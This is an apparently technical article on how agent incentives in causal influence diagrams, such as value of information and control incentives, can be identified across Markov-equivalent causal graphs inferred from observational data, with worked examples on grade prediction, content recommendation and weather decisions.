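# Which agent incentives can be read from observational data: incentive verdicts across Markov-equivalent causal graphs

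## Incentive questions and graphs that fit the same data

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes are variables, its arrows run from causes to effects, and special nodes mark the agent's choice and the utility it maximises. Researchers use it to work out what an optimising agent has reason to observe, respond to or control, without looking inside the agent. The method assumes the arrows are known. When researchers must infer them from observational data, several graphs usually fit equally well, and those graphs may imply different incentives for the agent. Working out how much the incentives can differ requires both a graphical theory of incentives, developed mostly from 2019 onwards, and a separately developed theory of which causal graphs can be distinguished using data, which was in place by 1990.

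### The diagram, the model and the policy

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines a causal influence diagram as a directed acyclic graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each node is a decision, a utility or, if it is neither, a structure node. Utilities have no children. The parents of the decision are called observations, and the agent knows their values when it decides.

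Two examples recur in this literature. Fox, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *PyCID*, the description of a software library for these diagrams, list their arrows in full. In the grade-prediction example a university trains a model to predict applicants' grades:

- race → high school → education → grade → accuracy
- high school → prediction ← gender
- prediction → accuracy

The prediction is the decision and accuracy is the utility. In the content-recommendation example an algorithm chooses posts to maximise a user's clicks, relying on a rough model of what the user thinks:

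- original opinions → model of opinions → posts → clicks
- original opinions → influenced opinions ← posts
- influenced opinions → clicks

Neither list contains a number. Turning a graph into a quantified problem requires what Everitt and colleagues call a structural causal influence model. This model gives every variable a finite range of values, and gives every node except the decision a function that computes its value from its parents and a private noise term. The noise terms are independent, so any common cause of two variables has to appear in the graph as a separate node.

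The decision has no function until the agent supplies one, called a policy, which maps observations to decisions and may be random. A policy is optimal if no other policy achieves a higher expected sum of the utilities. In a very small example from Fox and colleagues, the applicant's information is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model scores 1 for a prediction that matches it. The optimal policy copies the information and has an expected utility of 1, compared with one half for a predictor that cannot see the information.

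Specifying a policy turns the model into an ordinary structural causal model, in which one can ask what would happen if an intervention set a variable to a chosen value. The definitions and theorems below all concern diagrams with one decision. According to Everitt and colleagues, one decision is enough to model supervised learning, bandit problems and the choice of a whole policy in a Markov decision process.

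### Which observations matter

The graph alone can often show that some of what an agent can observe is not worth observing. This is done with d-separation, the graphical test for conditional independence. A path between two variables can follow arrows in either direction. A set Z of variables whose values are already known blocks a path if Z contains the middle node B of a chain (A → B → C) or fork (A ← B → C) on the path. Z also blocks the path if the path contains a collider B (A → B ← C) and Z contains neither B nor any of its descendants. Z d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them; otherwise, they are d-connected given Z.

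*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) borrows an example from Judea Pearl. A burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, which prompts a call from the security company. Conditioning on the alarm d-separates the burglar from the call. It also connects the burglar and the earthquake, which were d-separated before, because an alarm without an earthquake points to a burglar.

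Variables that are d-separated given Z are independent given Z under every choice of functions and noise. If they are d-connected, at least one choice makes them dependent.

An observation is requisite if it is d-connected to the utilities downstream of the decision, given the decision and the other observations. In an example from the 2019 preprint, a system recommends a calorie intake after observing a user's step count and a walking distance estimated from that count. The step count is requisite because it gives information about physical activity, which affects fitness. The distance estimate adds no information once the step count is known, so it is not requisite.

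The conditioning set must leave out the observation under test. An earlier criterion by Nielsen and Jensen (1999) conditioned on all the observations. Everitt and colleagues point out that this criterion, taken literally, would miss the relevance of high school in the grade example.

The minimal reduction of the diagram omits every arrow into the decision from a non-requisite observation. In grade prediction, every path from gender to accuracy passes through the prediction or high school, which are both in the conditioning set. The minimal reduction therefore removes the arrow from gender to the prediction but keeps the one from high school.

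The deletion does not lower the agent's maximum expected utility. Everitt and colleagues prove that some optimal policy uses only requisite observations. From any optimal policy, we can construct a new one that always acts as the original would if the non-requisite observations had one fixed, possible value. Given the decision and the requisite observations, the downstream utilities are independent of the non-requisite observations, so the new policy has the same expected utility.

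### Four incentives and their graphical tests

A variable X has **value of information** when the agent could do better by observing X before deciding. Formally, the maximum expected utility is higher with an arrow X → D into the decision D than without it. X must not be a descendant of D, because the new arrow would then create a cycle. The test on the graph is to add X → D and check whether X is then a requisite observation. In the grade example, high school, education and grade pass this test. Race fails because the predictor already observes high school, which blocks the only path out of race.

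X has a **response incentive** when every optimal policy responds to X, meaning that for some setting of the noise terms, an intervention on X would change the decision D. The graph admits a response incentive on X exactly when its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to D. Race now meets the criterion, because a directed path runs from it to D through high school.

So race can have a response incentive without having value of information. Education and grade have value of information but no response incentive, because neither can affect the decision. Everitt and colleagues use this contrast in an argument about fairness. They prove that a sensitive attribute has a response incentive exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair, meaning that changing the attribute would change the decision. Removing high school from the predictor's inputs removes the response incentive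 on race. It also gives race value of information, because none of the remaining inputs provides the same information.

**Value of control** is present for X when the agent could attain more utility if it could also choose how X is set, by replacing the function for X with another function of the same inputs. The test is whether the minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to a utility. In the grade example, gender fails this test because its only path to accuracy begins with the deleted arrow. In content recommendation, every non-decision node passes, including the user's original opinions, which the recommender cannot change.

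An **instrumental control incentive** adds the condition that the agent can influence the variable. Suppose X alone took the value it would have had under some other decision d, while everything else followed from the actual decision. The incentive is present if, in some situation the agent can face, this would change expected utility under every optimal policy. The graphical test is whether a directed path runs from D through X to a utility. Without such a path, either D cannot affect X or X cannot affect any utility. The test gives the same result on the original graph and the minimal reduction, since a path that leaves D cannot return to it.

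Influenced opinions meet the criterion for an incentive, which worries people because a recommender may gain by shifting what its users think. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the algorithm for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user. This removes the arrow from influenced opinions to the utility, and so removes the incentive to influence opinions.

Leaving out the decision node itself, the four tests return the following lists.

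| Incentive on X | Test on the graph | Grade prediction | Content recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | X is requisite once X → D is added | high school, education, grade | original opinions, model of opinions |
| Response incentive | directed path X to D in the minimal reduction | race, high school | original opinions, model of opinions |
| Value of control | directed path X to U in the minimal reduction | race, high school, education, grade, accuracy | original opinions, model of opinions, influenced opinions, clicks |
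| Instrumental control incentive | directed path D to X to U | accuracy | influenced opinions, clicks |

Older papers use other names. The 2019 preprint uses "observation incentives" for value of information and "intervention incentives" for value of control. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) objected that those two notions cover things an agent cannot bring about. For example, a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation. They introduced the response incentive and a "control incentive", which became the instrumental control incentive in 2021.

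### What a graph admits and what a model has

Each of the four tests checks whether a graph admits an incentive, meaning that at least one model with that graph has it. Everitt and colleagues prove that all four tests are sound and complete. If a graph fails a test, no model with that graph has the incentive, whatever the model's functions. If it passes, some model with that graph has the incentive, though the model at hand may not.

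In the grade example, high school and grade can be dependent without high school having value of information or a response incentive. Suppose grades are high or low, half the applicants come from each of two schools, and the predictor scores 1 when it is right and 0 otherwise. If 70 per cent of students from one school and 60 per cent from the other get high grades, the best prediction is "high" for everyone. The predictor's expected score is 0.65 whether or not it sees the school, so neither incentive is present in this model.

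If the second figure is lowered to 40 per cent, a predictor that cannot use the school still predicts "high" for everyone and scores 0.55. A predictor that can use it predicts "low" for the second school and scores 0.65. Lowering the figure changes neither the graph nor the verdict that the graph admits the incentive.

Completeness does not follow from the known facts about d-separation, because a d-connected variable can shift the distribution of utility without changing which decision is best. Everitt and colleagues therefore had to construct, for each incentive, a model in which the optimal decision depends on the variable. The graphical tests also do not measure how strong an incentive is. Except where a particular model is mentioned, what follows is about whether a graph admits an incentive, since knowing which graphs fit the data can establish no more than knowing the true graph would.

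### Where the data come from

An influence model on its own generates no data, because the decision has no function. Data on a decision problem always come from some policy: the recommender that was running last year, or the admissions officers whom the predictor will replace. That policy completes the graph. The decision becomes one more random variable whose parents are its observations, and the joint distribution of everything in the record is a product,

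P(all variables) = π(decision | observations) × the product, over every other node X, of P(X | parents of X),

where π is the policy in force. The policy need not be optimal, and an analyst may know little about it. Changing it alters the distribution of the decision's descendants but leaves all other variables as they were.

The product form implies the Markov condition, which is that each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. Every d-separation in the completed graph therefore implies an independence in the data. An analyst who has the data but not the graph can try to infer the arrows from these independences. We assume for now that the data cover every node, and consider how much of the graph can be recovered this way.

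### Chains, forks and colliders

Three variables are enough to show the difficulty. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, compare four graphs on a, b and c in which b is adjacent to each of the others:

- the chain a → b → c
- the fork a ← b → c
- the reversed chain a ← b ← c
- the collider a → b ← c

Bayes' rule turns the parameters of any of the first three graphs into those of the others, since

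P(a) P(b|a) P(c|b) = P(b) P(a|b) P(c|b) = P(c) P(b|c) P(a|b).

The chain, the fork and the reversed chain can produce the same distributions. All three imply that a and c are independent given b, and no other independence. Observational data therefore cannot distinguish between them, however much is collected, even though a is a cause of c in the chain, an effect of c in the reversed chain, and neither in the fork. In the collider, a and c are independent when b is unknown but generally dependent once b is known, as with the burglar and the earthquake.

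Verma and Pearl's theorem extends this to graphs of any size. Two directed acyclic graphs are equivalent if and only if they have the same adjacencies and the same v-structures. A v-structure is a pair of arrows pointing into the same node from two nodes that are not adjacent, as in the collider above.

Both properties can be determined from the independences a graph implies. Two nodes are adjacent exactly when no set of other variables d-separates them. If a and b are not adjacent but share a neighbour c, then c is a collider between them exactly when no set containing c d-separates them. Equivalent graphs must therefore have the same adjacencies and the same colliders of this kind. Conversely, Verma and Pearl argue by induction that graphs which share both have matching open paths, and so imply the same independences. A Markov equivalence class is the set of all directed acyclic graphs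 that imply the same independences.

The theorem assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions. Under stronger assumptions, it can be possible to distinguish equivalent graphs from data. *Equivalence class selection of categorical graphical models* (2021) mentions one such case as a caveat to the theorem: Peters and Bühlmann's result that this is possible in principle for Gaussian variables with equal variance.

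### One drawing for the whole class

A class can contain many graphs, so it is usually summarized by a completed partially directed acyclic graph (CPDAG), also called the essential graph or, by Verma and Pearl, the completed pattern. The CPDAG has the same adjacencies as every member of the class. *Membership Testing in Markov Equivalence Classes via Independence Query Oracles* (2024) defines an edge as directed if it points the same way in every member, and undirected if its direction differs between members. The chain, the fork and the reversed chain share the CPDAG a — b — c, which has no arrowheads. The collider is the only member of its class, so its CPDAG keeps both arrowheads.

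Some arrows outside the v-structures are also common to all members. In the alarm example, the v-structure is burglar → alarm ← earthquake, and the remaining arrow is alarm → call. Reversing that arrow would create a new v-structure, burglar → alarm ← call, because burglar and call are not adjacent. So alarm → call is forced, and this graph too has no equivalent but itself. Arrows can also be forced because reversing them would create a cycle. The Meek rules, a short list of orientation steps, find all forced arrows outside the v-structures when applied repeatedly until nothing changes, as *Size of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes in Random DAG Models* (2019) explains.

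Verma and Pearl describe how to get the same drawing from data:

1. For each pair of variables, search for a set that makes them independent, and join the pair with an undirected edge if no such set exists.
2. For each non-adjacent pair with a common neighbour, test whether the pair is still independent once the neighbour joins the separating set. If not, point both edges at the neighbour.
3. Add the arrowheads that are forced.

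The procedure also assumes faithfulness, which means that the data show no independences beyond those the causal graph implies. Verma and Pearl state this as the requirement that the distribution be "dag-isomorphic". Inferring the graph from the data requires this assumption because the Markov condition only guarantees the converse, that each d-separation in the graph implies an independence in the data.

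The procedure returns the wrong class when parameters cancel so exactly that two causally linked variables look unrelated. Verma and Pearl cite a result of Spirtes and colleagues that, under reasonable assumptions, such cancellations have measure zero, so parameters drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never produce one. This argument is weaker for a policy, because someone designed it rather than drawing its parameters at random.

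### Fixed and flipping queries

An incentive query is the question of whether a graph admits a given incentive on a given variable. When the data determine only a class of graphs, one can answer the query for each graph in the class. The query is fixed if the answer is the same for every graph, and flipping otherwise. Some graphs may be impossible for reasons unrelated to the data, for example because they contain an arrow out of a utility or an arrow from the decision to something the agent saw beforehand. The remaining graphs form the restricted class, and a query that flips over the full class may be fixed over the restricted one.

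Grade prediction supplies one query of each kind, by a derivation that needs only the theorem and the tests above.

The graph has two v-structures, one where high school and gender both point to the prediction and one where grade and prediction both point to accuracy. These fix the direction of four of its seven edges. The other three edges form the line race — high school — education — grade. No two arrows on this line may point to the same node, since that would create a new v-structure, so they must all point away from a single starting node. Any of the four nodes can be the start, and none of these choices creates a cycle, so the class has exactly four members. In all four, the prediction has the same two observations and accuracy has no children, so knowledge of the decision problem rules none of them out.

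The value-of-information query for high school has the same answer in all four equivalent graphs. In each, the path from high school through education and grade to accuracy has no colliders, and neither the prediction nor gender lies on it, so high school is requisite.

Whether the graph admits a response incentive on race, by contrast, depends on which of the four graphs is correct. It does only if the line starts at race, which gives the directed path race → high school → prediction. In the other three graphs, the arrow runs from high school to race, so race has no children and there is no incentive. We know that schools do not determine their pupils' race, which rules out those three graphs, but this knowledge does not come from the independences, and we might not have similar knowledge about less familiar variables.

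In the fourth post of their series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues give a reason to expect such differences. Information can flow in both directions along a causal arrow (wet ground is evidence of rain, and rain is evidence of wet ground), but influence flows only forward. Value of information depends on the flow of information, and the other three incentives depend on the flow of influence, though two of those three also involve d-separation through the minimal reduction. Building on work by Miller and colleagues (2019), they also argue that most types of incentive cannot be inferred without a causal model, but they leave open exactly which types strictly require one. A Markov equivalence class contains less information than a causal model, but it fixes every adjacency and the direction of some arrows. The question is therefore which incentive queries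 have the same answer in every graph in the class, and which do not.

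## What knowing the decision's inputs adds

In grade prediction, facts about the decision problem ruled out none of the four equivalent graphs, because the v-structures had already fixed the direction of every edge connected to the prediction or to accuracy. When the data don't determine the directions of the edges connected to the decision, such facts can rule out most of the equivalent graphs before anyone runs an experiment.

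The people who build a system usually know which variables its policy takes as input, which variables precede the decision, and what the system maximises. Everitt and colleagues point out that the causal arrows often follow directly from the design of the agent and its objective.

### Turning design facts into arrows

*Causal inference and causal explanation with background knowledge* (Meek, 1995) represents outside knowledge about a graph as a list of required arrows and a list of forbidden arrows. Facts about an agent's design fit this format. If the policy takes a user's profile H as input to the decision D, H → D is required. If it does not take the user's later opinion O as input, O → D is forbidden, so any edge inferred from the data between O and D must be D → O. A complete list of inputs therefore orients every edge at the decision, as randomising the decision would. The convention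 that utilities have no children forbids every arrow out of a utility U.

The list of inputs has to describe the policy that generated the data. An engineer may know exactly which inputs next month's recommender will use but have only a vague idea of which ones last year's used.

### Meek's four rules

One known arrow can determine the direction of other edges, because the Meek rules apply to arrows supplied from outside the data as well as those found in it. *Active causal structure learning with advice* (2023) states the rules in symbols, roughly as follows. Each rule turns an undirected edge a — b into a → b.

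1. If c → a, and c is not adjacent to b, then a → b. The opposite arrow would create a new v-structure, c → a ← b.
2. If a → c → b, then a → b. The opposite arrow would close a cycle.
3. If a is adjacent to both c and d, c → b ← d, and c and d are not adjacent, then a → b. With b → a instead, rule 2 would give c → a and d → a, which is a new v-structure.
4. If a is adjacent to both c and d, d → c → b, and d is not adjacent to b, then a → b. With b → a instead, rule 2 would give first c → a and then d → a, and d → a ← b would be a new v-structure.

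Meek proved that the first three rules find every forced arrow when the only starting point is the v-structures in the data. The fourth is needed only when someone adds outside knowledge. This is because, by a lemma in the same paper, any CPDAG that contains c → b and b — a also contains c → a. In the situation rule 4 describes, the lemma would give c → a, then rule 2 would give d → a, and rule 1 would give a → b, so rule 4 would add nothing. The lemma can fail once an engineer supplies an arrow.

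### The maximally oriented graph

To add knowledge to a CPDAG, Meek's procedure orients one required arrow, applies the four rules until nothing changes, and moves on to the next. The result is a maximally oriented partially directed acyclic graph, or MPDAG. "Maximally oriented" means that both directions of every remaining undirected edge occur among the graphs that fit the data and the knowledge. All knowledge about the decision's parents and the utility nodes takes the form of required and forbidden arrows, so an MPDAG can always represent the restricted class exactly.

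An MPDAG looks like a CPDAG but is easier to misread. Perković, Kalisch and Maathuis (2017), in *Interpreting and using CPDAGs with background knowledge*, give an example with four nodes, p, q, r and s, where every pair is adjacent except p and r. The class of DAGs with these adjacencies and no v-structures has ten members. Learning that s → q removes five of them, but none of the orientation rules applies, so the other four edges stay undirected. In the resulting MPDAG, q cannot be an ancestor of s, even though the undirected path q — r — s seems to allow q → r → s. That orientation would form a cycle with s → q.

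This cannot happen in a CPDAG, whose undirected parts can be oriented independently of each other and of the arrows. In an MPDAG, Perković and colleagues call a path possibly causal only if no arrow in the graph, whether or not it is part of the path, runs from a later node on the path to an earlier one. Incentive analysis has to account for these arrows because three of the four graphical tests check for directed paths.

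### A recommender with 36 possible graphs

The following derivation uses only Verma and Pearl's theorem and Meek's rules. A recommender sees a user's profile H, which is related to a background attribute A such as age group. It chooses which posts to show, D. The other variables are the user's later opinion O, the watch time W and the utility U. Suppose the data show eight adjacencies and no v-structures:

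- A — H
- H — D, H — O, H — W, D — O, D — W, O — W
- W — U

The six edges in the middle line join every pair among H, D, O and W. Orienting them without a cycle means ordering the four nodes and pointing each arrow from the earlier node to the later one. There are 24 orders, and none creates a v-structure among the four, because every pair is adjacent.

The two outer edges each add one condition. A is adjacent only to H, so A → H creates a v-structure if any other arrow points into H. A → H is therefore allowed only when H comes first in the order, while H → A is always allowed. Likewise, U → W is allowed only when W comes first, and W → U is always allowed. Neither edge can be part of a cycle, since A and U have one neighbour each.

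So each order that starts with H or W gives two graphs, and each of the others gives one. The columns on the right of the table show how many graphs remain when each of three facts is known on its own.

| First of H, D, O, W | Orders | Graphs | U has no children | H → D | H is D's only parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 6 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| W | 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
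| O | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 36 | 30 | 21 | 4 |

Knowing that U has no children rules out the six graphs containing U → W. Knowing that H → D rules out every order with D before H, which is half of the orders that start with W or O and all of those that start with D. Together, these facts leave 18 graphs. With either fact or both, the MPDAG has no arrows beyond the ones supplied, because no rule applies.

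Knowing that H is D's only parent does much more, because it also rules out arrows into D from O and W. The steps are:

1. The list of inputs gives H → D, D → O and D → W.
2. Rule 2 gives H → O, from H → D → O, and H → W, from H → D → W.
3. Rule 1 gives W → U, because D → W and D is not adjacent to U.

The third step makes the separate fact about U redundant. The order must now begin with H and then D, so only O and W can still change places. The edge A — H can still point either way, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 graphs. Most of the reduction comes from knowing what the policy does not take as input. Knowing that the profile is one of the inputs leaves 21 graphs, whereas knowing that it is the only input leaves 4.

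No rule orients A — H or O — W. H has no other parent that would form an unshielded collider with A, and O and W have the same two parents, H and D, which are adjacent to each other. The directions of these two edges determine whether the graph admits a response incentive on the background attribute and an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

### Knowledge that comes in tiers

When each variable took its value is often the easiest thing to know. Bang and Didelez (2023), in *Do we become wiser with time?*, study tiered knowledge, where the analyst sorts all the variables into ordered tiers and no arrow may run from a later tier to an earlier one. This fixes the direction of every edge between tiers, though edges within a tier may remain undirected.

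For the recommender, the natural tiers are A and H, then D, then O, W and U. The edges that cross tiers become H → D, H → O, H → W, D → O and D → W, and rule 1 adds W → U. This leaves the same four graphs as before. In other cases, the tiers and the list of the policy's inputs can orient different edges. Suppose the data also contained a survey answer, given after the posts appeared and adjacent only to A. The tiers would orient that edge away from A, but the list of the policy's inputs would leave it open.

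Bang and Didelez prove that for tiered knowledge, rule 1 alone finds every arrow that follows from adding the knowledge to a CPDAG. They also prove that the resulting graph never contains the misleading kind of cycle in the four-node example above, so its undirected paths can be read as in a CPDAG.

How many edges a tiered ordering directs depends on which nodes it separates as well as on how many tiers it has. In one seven-node example, the data direct two edges and a three-tier ordering directs six. A two-tier ordering directs the same six, but a four-tier ordering that puts the earliest nodes in the same tier as the next node directs only five. In simulations on 6,000 random 25-node graphs, knowing the order of early nodes directed more edges than equally detailed knowledge of late ones, because rule 1 extends the direction of an early edge along the paths that follow it. The relative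 gain was larger in sparse graphs.

In the recommender, splitting the first tier determines the direction of A — H. If A is a birth year and H is a profile built up later, then A → H, which leaves two graphs. Directing the last edge requires knowing whether the opinion or the watch time came first, which may be hard to find out if both develop over the same session.

Later work extends tiers to other settings. *Improving Finite Sample Performance of Causal Discovery by Exploiting Temporal Structure* (2024) uses them during the search for the graph as well as afterwards. *Score-Based Causal Discovery with Temporal Background Information* (2025) combines them with methods that score whole graphs. *Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables* (2025) allows for hidden variables and overlapping datasets.

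Some knowledge cannot be translated into arrows. A product team may be sure that X affects Y without knowing how. If X and Y are not adjacent and two routes are possible, this may mean only that X → V or X → V′, and no set of arrowheads can express "or". *On the Representation of Pairwise Causal Background Knowledge* (2022) showed that an MPDAG cannot fully represent such knowledge, according to Schubert, Aslanidis and colleagues (2026) in *Integrating Background Knowledge for Scalable Causal Discovery*.

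### When the knowledge is wrong

Meek's procedure stops and reports failure if the graph already contains a forbidden arrow or the reverse of a required arrow, or if a required arrow joins two nonadjacent nodes. Failure means that no graph fits both the independences and the background knowledge. Suppose one colleague says that A → H in the recommender and another says that O → H. Each claim alone is compatible with the data, but once A → H is in the graph, rule 1 forces H → O, which contradicts the second claim.

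A failure does not show whether the engineer or the CPDAG is wrong. The CPDAG may be wrong, since independence tests on a finite sample make errors. The procedure can also fail when the engineer is right. If last year's policy received the user's gender but ignored it, the data will show no adjacency between gender and D, so requiring the arrow gender → D will fail. Forbidding D → gender is safer because it has no effect if the edge is absent and orients the edge correctly if it is present.

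An error about the inputs is more dangerous when it causes no failure. A single wrong arrow on an undirected edge of the CPDAG can never contradict the data. Suppose the logged policy also used an opinion that the user had stated before seeing the posts, recorded as O. The true arrow is then O → D. An analyst who believes that H was the only input will still get four graphs, with no warning that all four are wrong.

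More data will not reveal the mistake. In *From Guess2Graph*, Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues (2025) point out that when an algorithm treats expert claims as constraints, false claims can cause errors that persist however large the sample is. They propose using the expert's guesses only to order the algorithm's independence tests, so that the tests still determine the result. In their experiments, this improved performance by up to 30 per cent when the expert was accurate. But the method cannot replace design knowledge here, because independence tests cannot determine the direction of the edges that a CPDAG leaves undirected.

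Schubert and colleagues measured the effect of mistakes by giving search algorithms knowledge in which 10 per cent of the adjacencies and orientations, and 5 per cent of the claimed non-adjacencies, were false. The algorithms' estimates of causal effects got further from the truth as they received more of this knowledge. The estimates improved when the knowledge was correct and the independence tests were error-free.

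Schubert and colleagues also found that widely used software can draw false conclusions from true knowledge. Suppose the true graph is X → Y → Z, and the user correctly specifies that X and Z are not adjacent. The packages pcalg and causal-learn then skip the test for that pair and treat X and Z as independent without conditioning on anything. Because this assumed separating set is empty and so does not contain Y, pcalg returns the collider X → Y ← Z. In the recommender, an engineer who correctly specified that A and D are not adjacent could get A → H ← D in the same way, which reverses the edge from the policy's input H to D. Schubert and colleagues avoid this by postponing the test instead of skipping it. Another safeguard is to learn the CPDAG from the data alone and add the knowledge afterwards. Mistaken knowledge can then misdirect edges, but it cannot add or remove any.

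Bang and Didelez suggest merging tiers when people disagree about their order. If it is unclear whether O came before or after D, the analyst can put D, O, W and U in one tier and keep only A and H before it. This gives H → D, H → O and H → W, and rule 1 gives W → U. D, O and W can then come in any order and A — H can point either way, which makes 6 × 2 = 12 graphs. There are three times as many graphs as before, but they include the true graph even if the policy did use O.

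### Metrics that affect other things

Applying the no-children convention to the wrong node produces a false causal claim. Suppose the team treats watch time as the utility because the recommender maximises it. The convention then forbids W → O, so the open edge must be O → W. But hours of viewing may well change what people think, and if so, W → O is correct. The data fit both directions, so they cannot reveal the error, and the team will conclude that the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on opinion when the true graph does not.

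The solution is to split the metric into two nodes. Watch time remains a structure node W, which can affect opinions, return visits or anything else. A separate node U represents the reward the agent receives for watch time, and its only arrow is W → U. This leaves the agent's problem unchanged and ensures that U has no children.

If U is an exact copy of W, the analyst should leave U out of the data used to find the graph. Conditioning on U would fix the value of W, so W would appear independent of H, D and O, and the search would delete edges that exist. The analyst can learn the graph over A, H, D, O and W, then add W → U. The five-node class has 30 members, one for each of the 24 orders and one more for each of the six orders that allow A → H. These correspond to the 30 graphs in the table in which U has no children.

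## Verdicts that hold in every equivalent graph

If the analyst knows the decision's inputs, then in every equivalent graph with those inputs, the same variables have value of information and the agent can ignore the same observations. These verdicts depend on what one variable reveals about another, and equivalent graphs imply the same independences.

Everitt and colleagues come close to this result in a footnote, where they remark that their results on value of information and materiality do not require the diagram to be causal. (An observation is material if the agent would do worse without it.) But they do not show that equivalent graphs must agree about incentives. Equivalent graphs fit the same data, which one past policy generated, whereas an incentive depends on how the agent would do under policies that perhaps nobody has tried. The derivation below shows that the graphs agree by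 combining Verma and Pearl's theorem with the graphical tests for incentives.

### The decision has the same descendants

Let G and G′ be two equivalent graphs in which the decision D has the same parents, and let X be any variable other than D and those parents. Then X is a descendant of D exactly when X and D are d-connected given D's parents:

- If X is not a descendant of D, the Markov condition applies, so D's parents d-separate D from X.
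- If X is a descendant of D, a directed path runs from D to X. The path has no colliders, and no parent of D lies on it, since that would create a cycle. Conditioning on D's parents therefore leaves the path open.

G and G′ have the same d-separations, and D has the same parents in both, so D also has the same descendants in both. The same utilities are therefore downstream of the decision in both graphs.

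*A Transformational Characterization of Equivalent Bayesian Network Structures* (Chickering, 2013) gives a second way to see this. An arrow A → B is covered if B's parents are A and all of A's parents. Chickering proves that one can turn any graph into any equivalent graph by reversing covered arrows one at a time, without leaving the equivalence class. Only the arrows on which the two graphs disagree need to be reversed. So if reversing a single covered arrow always preserves a property, all equivalent graphs share it. Chickering uses this method to show, for example, that equivalent graphs need the same number of parameters.

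The method also works for the restricted class. G and G′ agree on every arrow at D, so the method never reverses any of those arrows. Suppose it reverses a covered arrow A → B between two other nodes. Any directed path from D to A or B must first enter the pair through a parent that A and B share, so D can reach both nodes whichever way the arrow points. The reversal therefore leaves D's descendants unchanged. This argument fails only if D is A or B. For instance, reversing a covered arrow D → B turns one of the decision's effects into one of its inputs.

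### The same observations are requisite

The test for value of information adds an arrow X → D and checks whether X is then requisite. Equivalence relates the original graphs, so we need a version of the test that does not alter them. Everitt and colleagues give one in their appendix, where they prove that a graph admits value of information for X, a non-descendant of D, exactly when X is d-connected to the utilities downstream of D, given D and all the observations other than X.

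This condition depends only on the non-descendants of D, the downstream utilities, the observations and the d-separations, which are all the same in G and G′. The two graphs therefore admit value of information for the same variables. If X is already an observation, the condition is the definition of a requisite observation, so G and G′ also have the same requisite observations.

In grade prediction, every value-of-information verdict is therefore the same in all four equivalent graphs. Race has no value of information in any of them, even though the edge between it and high school can point either way.

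The minimal reductions of G and G′ are also equivalent. The same arrows into D disappear from both graphs, so the adjacencies still match. The v-structures require more care, because deleting an arrow can create one as well as remove one:

1. A v-structure that uses a deleted arrow X → D disappears from both graphs.
2. A v-structure that uses no deleted arrow was in both graphs before and remains in both.
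3. A new v-structure can form only where X and D, no longer adjacent, both point to some node C. Suppose this happens in G. Since G and G′ agree on every arrow at D, G′ also contains X → D → C before the deletion. The edge between X and C must then be X → C in G′ too, because C → X would close a cycle. The new v-structure therefore appears in both graphs.

For example, suppose the university sends each applicant a letter that depends on their gender and predicted grade. Gender is still non-requisite, since the letter does not affect accuracy. Deleting the arrow gender → prediction creates the v-structure gender → letter ← prediction. No equivalent graph with the same inputs to the prediction can have letter → gender, because that arrow would create the cycle letter → gender → prediction → letter.

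The minimal reductions therefore imply the same independences, but their directed paths may differ. Response incentives and value of control depend on those paths.

### The information is worth the same amount

The result also covers how much value information has, not only whether it has any. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) defines the value of information of X as the difference between the highest expected utility attainable with the arrow X → D and the highest attainable without it. This difference depends on the model, but it is the same in equivalent graphs that fit the same data and share the decision's inputs.

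To see why, recall that the distribution of the logged data is a product in which a new policy replaces only the decision's factor, so

P_new(all variables) = P_logged(all variables) × π_new(decision | observations) / π_logged(decision | observations).

The graph affects this formula only through the list of observations, so two graphs with the same list predict the same consequences for every policy.

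In particular, let o be a set of values for the observations, and let do(d) mean that someone sets the decision to d. Once we condition on d and o, the logged policy's factor is a constant and cancels, which gives

E[U | do(d), o] = E[U | d, o].

An agent that observes o can therefore attain at most

Σ P(o) × max over d of E[U | d, o],

where the sum runs over all possible values of o. If the agent also observed a non-descendant X, we would add X to o and use the same formula. All of these quantities can be computed from the logged data. This requires the logged policy to have tried every decision in every context, because the data contain no outcomes for a decision that the policy never made. It also requires the data to include every variable in the graph.

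An example from Shachter, in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, shows how this works. A traveller sees a weather forecast, chooses a holiday activity, and gets satisfaction that depends on the activity and the weather:

- weather → forecast → activity → satisfaction
- weather → satisfaction

If we know that the forecast is the only input to the choice, only one other equivalent graph remains, and it has forecast → weather instead of weather → forecast.

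Suppose that good and bad weather are equally likely, and that the forecast is right 80 per cent of the time in either case. A day at the beach scores 10 in good weather and 0 in bad, and a museum always scores 6. After a good forecast, the beach has an expected score of 8, so it is the better choice. After a bad forecast, its expected score is 2, so the museum is better. The best policy with the forecast therefore scores 7 on average. Without a forecast, the museum is the best choice and scores 6, so the forecast is worth 1. Knowing the weather itself would raise the average to 8, so it is worth another 1 to someone who already has the forecast. These figures are the same whichever way the arrow between weather and forecast points.

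The expected score for going to the beach without a forecast is the average of the beach scores for each forecast, 8 and 2, weighted by how often each forecast occurs overall. This gives 5, which is less than the museum's 6. The average score of past travellers who went to the beach cannot replace this figure, because they did well partly by using the forecast to decide when to go. Suppose that they went 90 per cent of the time after a good forecast and 10 per cent after a bad one. Those who went had good weather 74 per cent of the time, so their average score was 7.4. Using 7.4 instead of 5 would give the forecast a value of 7 − 7.4 = −0.4, which is impossible because the traveller could always ignore the forecast.

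### Arc reversal in older influence diagrams

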